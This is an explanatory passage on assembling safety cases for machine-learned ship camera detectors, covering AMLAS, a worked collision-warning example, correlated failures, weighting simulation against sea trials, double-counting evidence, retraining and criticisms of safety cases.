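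## How can the different kinds of evidence be combined into one safety argument?

A flag state that has to approve a detector will receive results in different units. Bureau Veritas' example report gives an accuracy of 0.905 on the test set, 0.88 under attack and 0.82 on OOD data. Their average, 0.87, is meaningless for safety because the ship won't spend a third of its time under attack. Simulations and sea trials produce counts of encounters, which can't be averaged with accuracies. In a safety case, the developer instead states what each result supports and explains why the results together are enough.

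### Claim, argument and evidence

The claim is what the developer wants the flag state to accept, for example that a detector finds small boats in time. The evidence might be a test in which it found 392 of 400 boats. The argument is the developer's explanation of why those 400 boats resemble the ones the ship will meet, and why missing 2 per cent is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that a safety case must state the scope in which it is valid.

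Most safety cases are structured as trees. The top claim splits into sub-claims, which split again until each one is narrow enough for a test to support it. Many developers draw the tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard notation with separate symbols for claims, evidence, context and assumptions. This lets a reviewer see and challenge an assumption such as "an officer is on the bridge".

### The six stages of AMLAS

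AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned model. Each stage of the method includes a template argument that the developer fills in. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published the first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The latest published version is in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which illustrates the method with a car's camera detector for stop signs.

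In the first stage, safety engineers work out what the component must do, regardless of the technology it uses. For the car, they start with the number of stop signs it will encounter and the number it is allowed to miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps based on how a careful driver performs. From these they derive the requirement that the component detect a stop sign in 95 per cent of frames in which one is within 80 metres. Another requirement limits false detections to less than 1 per cent of frames.

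The second stage turns these into requirements for the model. In the example, mean average precision must be at least 0.90, including at set levels of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. This translation can easily go wrong. A detector that finds 90 per cent of signs with no false alarms, and never finds the rest, has an average precision of 0.90 but misses twice as many signs as the first stage allows. Paterson and colleagues require the developer to show that meeting the threshold also satisfies the original requirements. One way is to simulate a car whose detector only just meets the threshold and check whether it is still safe.

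The third stage covers data, which should be relevant to the place of use, complete, accurately labelled and balanced between classes. The developer prepares three sets: development data, internal test data and verification data. In the fourth stage, the development team trains candidate models, records the reasons for its choices and selects a model using the internal test data.

In the fifth stage, a team independent of the developers verifies the chosen model on data the developers haven't seen. Paterson and colleagues want these data to be realistic but hard, with more of the difficult cases than the model will meet in service, so a verification score on them is not an estimate of the average error at sea. A safety case needs both a representative test set and a difficult one, each clearly labelled.

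The sixth stage covers installation. The car's small computer runs a simplified version of the model with less precise parameters, so the developer repeats the verification tests on that computer. The developer also lists the assumptions behind the approval and arranges to monitor them in service. If any stage fails, the developer may have to return to an earlier one.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a complete safety case for a pedestrian-detecting emergency brake, counts 34 items of evidence that AMLAS produces. Murali (2026), in *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*, describes work at the defence company Thales UK to align the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS, with stricter demands as autonomy increases. AMLAS focuses on supervised learning, in which each training example is labelled with the right answer. One team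 has applied it to a reinforcement-learning system that recommends treatment for sepsis, but Paterson and colleagues say it still needs adapting for reinforcement-learning systems, which would include many learned collision-avoidance programs. AMLAS also covers only the learned component, so the rest of the ship needs its own safety case.

### A collision warning for the officer

Suppose the container ship's camera detector only warns the officer on watch and never steers. (All figures in this case are invented.) *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for perception in cars, expresses the top claim as a limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception, assuming that everything else works as designed. A similar claim for the ship is:

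*Within the ODD, in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with a vessel on a collision course does the officer notice the danger too late to avoid it.*

To test this, the developer has to define "too late". If the officer needs one minute to react and the ship needs three to get clear, the warning must come at least four minutes before the ships would meet. Two ships approaching at a combined 24 knots are then 1.6 miles apart. With visibility at the ODD's limit of two miles, the detector has one minute to find the other ship, or 60 frames at one frame a second. If the warning program needs ten detections to confirm a target, the detector must pick up the ship in at least ten of those 60 frames.

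The developer then divides the permitted failures between two safeguards. The camera system may warn late, or not at all, in one encounter in 100. The officer, using radar and a normal lookout, may overlook one in ten of the vessels the camera system missed. Multiplying these two rates gives the limit of one in 1,000.

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The camera system warns in time in 99 of 100 encounters inside the ODD | Test set, grouped by voyage | Conditions that are rare in the test set |
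| It still does so near the ODD's edge, and tells the officer when it is outside | OOD tests at several levels of each condition | Conditions nobody listed |
| No change within stated limits, such as low sun on wet glass or a false position, silently removes a warning | Adversarial tests | Larger changes, and how often any of them occur |
| The officer avoids a collision in nine of ten encounters that the camera system misses | Simulation with officers at the controls | Errors in the simulator, and officers who expect a test |
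| The installed camera, computer and crew perform as they did in the tests | Sea trials | Rare events |

The adversarial results can't be included in the multiplication, because the search finds worst cases without measuring how often they occur. If it finds that low sun on wet glass hides a boat, the developer has to correct the fault, exclude the condition from the ODD or estimate how often it occurs. The number of corrected faults is also poor evidence for the top claim, because correcting many faults that rarely cause failures hardly changes the failure rate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) cites an old study of large IBM systems in which over 60 per cent of faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

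Sub-claims can also fail when one component doesn't meet another's assumptions. In *Modular assurance of an Autonomous Ferry using Contract-Based Design*, Glomsrud, Kemna and colleagues (2024) write a contract for each part of a ferry's collision-avoidance system, listing its guarantees and the assumptions they depend on. The motion planner guarantees a safe distance only if it receives obstacle positions within an agreed accuracy, which the part that observes the surroundings must guarantee. On the container ship, the detector might locate boats to within 150 metres while the warning program is designed for errors of up to 50 metres. The warnings would then be wrong even if both components passed their own tests.

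Glomsrud and colleagues also set three conditions for simulation to count as evidence. The tests must cover enough of the possible behaviour, the results must be in a form that can be used with the acceptance criteria, and the simulator must represent the component's surroundings well enough. They gave no numbers for the agreed accuracies and left the methods for meeting the three conditions to further research, so the ferry's safety case was still incomplete.

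Computer Weekly reports that Lloyd's Register assessed a commercial bridge system from Orca AI on precision, recall and crew feedback. Precision and recall are relevant to the first sub-claim, and crew feedback helps with the fourth, but a claim about whole encounters would also need a measured rate of late warnings.

### When fog blinds both safeguards

Suppose tests show that the officer overlooks only one vessel in 100, much better than the one in ten that the safety case allows. If the camera system also misses one in 100, it's tempting to multiply the two and conclude that both miss the same vessel once in 10,000 encounters. This is correct only if the misses are independent. The general formula is:

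P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(officer misses, given that the camera missed)

If fog hides vessels from both the camera and the officer, the officer might overlook 30 per cent of those the camera missed. Both would then miss 0.01 × 0.3, or 3 in 1,000 vessels, which is 30 times the first estimate and three times the limit in the top claim.

This can happen even if neither safeguard influences the other. Suppose one encounter in 30 takes place in thin fog, with visibility just above two miles. Each safeguard misses 30 per cent of vessels in fog and none in clear weather, so each misses one in 100 overall. Even if their misses in fog are independent, both fail in 1/30 × 0.3 × 0.3 of encounters, which is again 3 in 1,000. In fog, the rate is 9 in 100. The developer should therefore calculate the combined rate separately for each condition, and may have to raise the ODD's visibility limit.

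Independence is attractive partly because it saves so much testing. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a formula for the number of failure-free tests that each of n independent safeguards needs:

N = −ln(α/n) / p^(1/n)

Here p is the permitted failure rate of the whole system and 1 − α is the confidence. For two safeguards, a permitted failure rate of one in 10,000 and 95 per cent confidence, N is about 370 encounters per safeguard, compared with about 30,000 for testing the whole system directly. But the developer needs about 300 camera misses with no mistake by the officer to confirm by counting that the officer overlooks fewer than one in 100 of the vessels the camera misses. If the camera misses one vessel per 100 encounters, collecting 300 misses also takes about 30,000 encounters.

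Gottschalk and colleagues trained image classifiers on handwritten characters and small photographs to see whether their errors were independent. Even between the most different networks, errors had a correlation of about 0.60. If two safeguards each miss one case in 100, that correlation would mean both miss the same case about 6 times in 1,000. Using different simulated sensors lowered the correlation more, but not enough to achieve the reduction in test data that independent errors would allow.

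Later work on cars has identified physical causes that affect several sensors. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that strong light disrupted both the camera and the lidar (a laser scanner) and greatly increased safety violations. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), radar and lidar may both miss a stationary object because their software has trouble separating it from the background. They could miss an anchored boat near a breakwater for the same reason. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds software faults, such as frozen or delayed frames, that corrupt data before the system combines it with data from other sensors. A developer should list these shared causes and others, such as a common power supply or clock, before multiplying any probabilities.

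### How much is a simulated encounter worth?

Suppose the complete camera system has given 2 late warnings in 1,000 simulated encounters and none in 200 encounters at sea. To combine these counts, an assessor can choose a weight w, the number of sea encounters that one simulated encounter is worth. A uniform prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely before the tests. With this prior, the estimated failure rate is:

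(1 + 2w + 0) / (2 + 1,000w + 200)

| Weight of a simulated encounter | Estimated failure rate | 95 per cent upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/202, or 0.50% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.2/302, or 0.40% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 3/1,202, or 0.25% | 0.5% |

The first sub-claim allows a rate of 1 per cent. If the flag state requires the upper bound to meet this limit, the system fails at a weight of 0.1, begins to pass at about one-sixth, and passes easily at full weight. Two competent assessors who chose different weights could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same tests.

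The estimate also depends on the prior. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative, gives more probability to very low failure rates than a uniform prior does. With Jeffreys' prior and the sea encounters alone, the estimate is 0.5/201 (0.25 per cent), the same as with a uniform prior and fully weighted simulation. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), on testing automated cars, concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics doesn't by itself justify less real-world testing.

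A developer could also get round a low weight by running more simulations. With 100,000 simulated encounters, 200 late warnings and a weight of 0.1, the simulations count as 10,000 encounters, and the 200 encounters at sea hardly affect the result. A cap on the total weight prevents this. For example, the flag state could let the simulations count as no more encounters than the sea trials. In the original example, this gives a weight of 0.2 and an upper bound of 0.93 per cent, which only just passes.

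The best way to justify a weight is to compare the simulator's results with real ones. Zhao and colleagues propose a measure, Risk Estimation Fidelity, that tests whether the failure rates in simulation and reality agree within a set tolerance at a set confidence. In their worked example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 scenarios on the road (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The tolerance is 2 percentage points and the required confidence is 95 per cent. The calculated confidence is only about 83 per cent, so the simulator fails. After its developers improve it, it produces 58 near-misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9 per cent) and passes.

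The developers then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and get a rate of 2.83 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.69 to 2.98. That interval is for the rate in the simulator. The rate on the road could still differ from this by 2 points under the tolerance, so a safety case that quoted only the interval would greatly overstate what the tests had shown.

Zhao and colleagues also warn that the comparison is unreliable for rare failures, because a small real sample will usually contain none. In the ship's case, if the true rate of late warnings at sea were 1 per cent, 200 encounters would still have a 13 per cent chance of including none. The simulated rate of 0.2 per cent could therefore be five times too low without the sea trials showing it. The developer can learn more by comparing a measurement that every encounter produces, such as the distance at which the detector first finds the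 other ship. Simulated results should also get less weight in conditions for which nobody has validated the simulator, such as high waves.

Some researchers use simulation to set the prior instead. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) does this for systems that protect cyclists and pedestrians, then updates the prior with fewer real tests. With simple counts like the ship's, this would amount to giving simulation full weight. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits it. Starting from that belief, 200 failure-free encounters give 98 per cent confidence that the rate is below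 1 per cent. If the initial confidence is 50 per cent, they give 86 per cent. Simulation can raise the initial confidence, but the assessor should also consider how often similar systems with similar evidence proved safe.

### Counting the same evidence twice

If one simulator supplies both the training and the test data, its errors can make a detector look better than it is. Suppose the simulator draws fog as an even grey layer. A detector trained on this fog might find 97 per cent of boats in simulated fog but only 80 per cent in real fog. Keeping the training and test images separate doesn't help, because both contain the same unrealistic fog. The developer needs real images, or at least a second simulator that draws fog differently.

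The same evidence can also be counted twice across two branches of the safety case. The developer may take the detector's miss rate from the test set and use it in the simulator to decide which vessels the system fails to see. If similar frames leaked from the training set into the test set, the miss rate is too low in both places. The simulation results then look like separate support for the first sub-claim, although they depend on the same incorrect miss rate.

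Double counting can also happen in the statistics. An assessor might use the 1,000 simulated encounters to set the prior and then add them again as test results. The upper bound would then fall from 0.52 to 0.42 per cent, even though there were no new encounters.

A table listing the recordings, simulator, labelling team and model version behind each result makes such overlaps easier to find. Even separate training and verification sets overlap in this way if the same people labelled both.

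### What retraining leaves valid

Murray, Rødseth and colleagues (2022) write in *Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* that a learned model's performance is bound to change over its life, which raises the question of how long an approval should hold. They consider it unrealistic to certify a ship whose software keeps learning while it operates. The usual alternative is to freeze the model and retrain it ashore periodically. After each retraining, the developer has to decide which parts of the old safety case still apply to the new model.

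| Evidence | What remains usable | What the developer has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | Images and labels that played no part in the retraining | The scores |
| OOD tests | Images of conditions still missing from the training data | The scores, with new conditions in place of any now in training |
| Adversarial tests | The list of permitted changes | The search, because the old attacks targeted the old parameters |
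| Simulation | Models of the hull, weather and traffic | The encounters, with the new model or its miss rates |
| Sea trials | Camera recordings and checks of the alarm | The detector's results, by running the new model on the recordings |

Recordings are especially useful for testing a warning system. The new model can process the same images as the old one, and the developer can compare their warnings for each encounter. This works less well for a system that steers, because a different decision would have changed what the camera saw afterwards. Even with a warning system, an earlier alarm might have made the officer turn sooner, so the comparison is only fair up to the first warning from either model.

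A model's overall score can improve even when retraining introduces new faults. Suppose the old model misses 95 of 1,000 test vessels and the new one misses 80. The new model may find 40 vessels that the old one missed but miss 25 that the old one found. If most of those 25 are unlit boats near the bow, the new model is more dangerous despite its better score. Murray and colleagues list the difficulty of understanding such changes after retraining among the challenges of approving learned models on ships.

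The 200 failure-free encounters at sea are evidence for the old model. If the new model gives timely warnings on all the recordings, they provide some evidence for it too, but the developer may already have used those recordings to decide whether to release it. A few new voyages, kept out of training and model selection, would be better evidence than another run on the same recordings.

### The case against safety cases

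People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may look for evidence that supports the claim, interpret unclear results in its favour and stop when the argument looks complete. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which proposes a stricter way of building safety cases, accepts that this confirmation bias is a natural concern. Outside reviewers help, but they mostly arrive near the end, when changes are expensive. *Safety cases for frontier AI* reports the criticism that safety cases give a false sense of assurance because they are very difficult to write adequately or review effectively.

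A developer can test the safety argument by searching for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. For the collision warning, a defeater might be that all the test voyages took place in summer, or that officers turn down the alarm at night. The developer records each defeater with the evidence against it. *Assurance 2.0* also suggests a counter-case, an argument for the opposite of the top claim. A team told to prove that the warning system is unsafe has a reason to look for conditions, such as foggy nights, in which the system performs worse than its average results suggest.

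How well these measures work depends on who carries them out. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists personal bias as a possible defeater, but developers are poorly placed to judge their own bias. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports that some practitioners use confidence assessments to counter confirmation bias, while others described obstacles such as poor guidance, a weak safety culture and doubts about whether to trust the assessments' results. A flag state could reduce the problem of bias by appointing the counter-case team itself and giving it access to the recordings.

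Critics also object to false precision. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) tests two ways of calculating confidence in a top claim from confidence in its sub-claims. If the container ship's five sub-claims each have 95 per cent confidence, multiplying them gives 77 per cent. Adding up the doubts gives 25 per cent, which leaves 75 per cent confidence. Multiplication requires the sub-claims to be independent, which they aren't if fog affects several of them, so adding the doubts is safer. To reach 99 per cent overall, each sub-claim would need about 99.8 per cent. The paper leaves open whether practical methods can reach the very high confidence that the most serious harms require.

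The experts' confidence values may also be less exact than the arithmetic. An expert who gives 95 per cent confidence in a simulator might have given 90 on another day, and multiplying five values of 90 per cent gives 59 per cent, compared with 77 for five values of 95. Some engineers would describe the remaining doubt in words instead, but a word like "adequate" can hide a bad assumption as easily as a number can. Standards add to the difficulty. Jungbauer, of the naval electronics company TKMS ATLAS ELEKTRONIK, points out that the American system-safety standard MIL-STD-882E was designed for deterministic software, so developers still need a way to fit a learned model's error rates into maritime safety cases based on fixed behaviour.

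Developers can reduce false precision by reporting how the result changes with each assumption. If they report "between 0.25 and 0.5 per cent, depending on the weight given to simulation" instead of "0.25 per cent", the flag state can see that more encounters at sea would be more useful than another thousand in the simulator.
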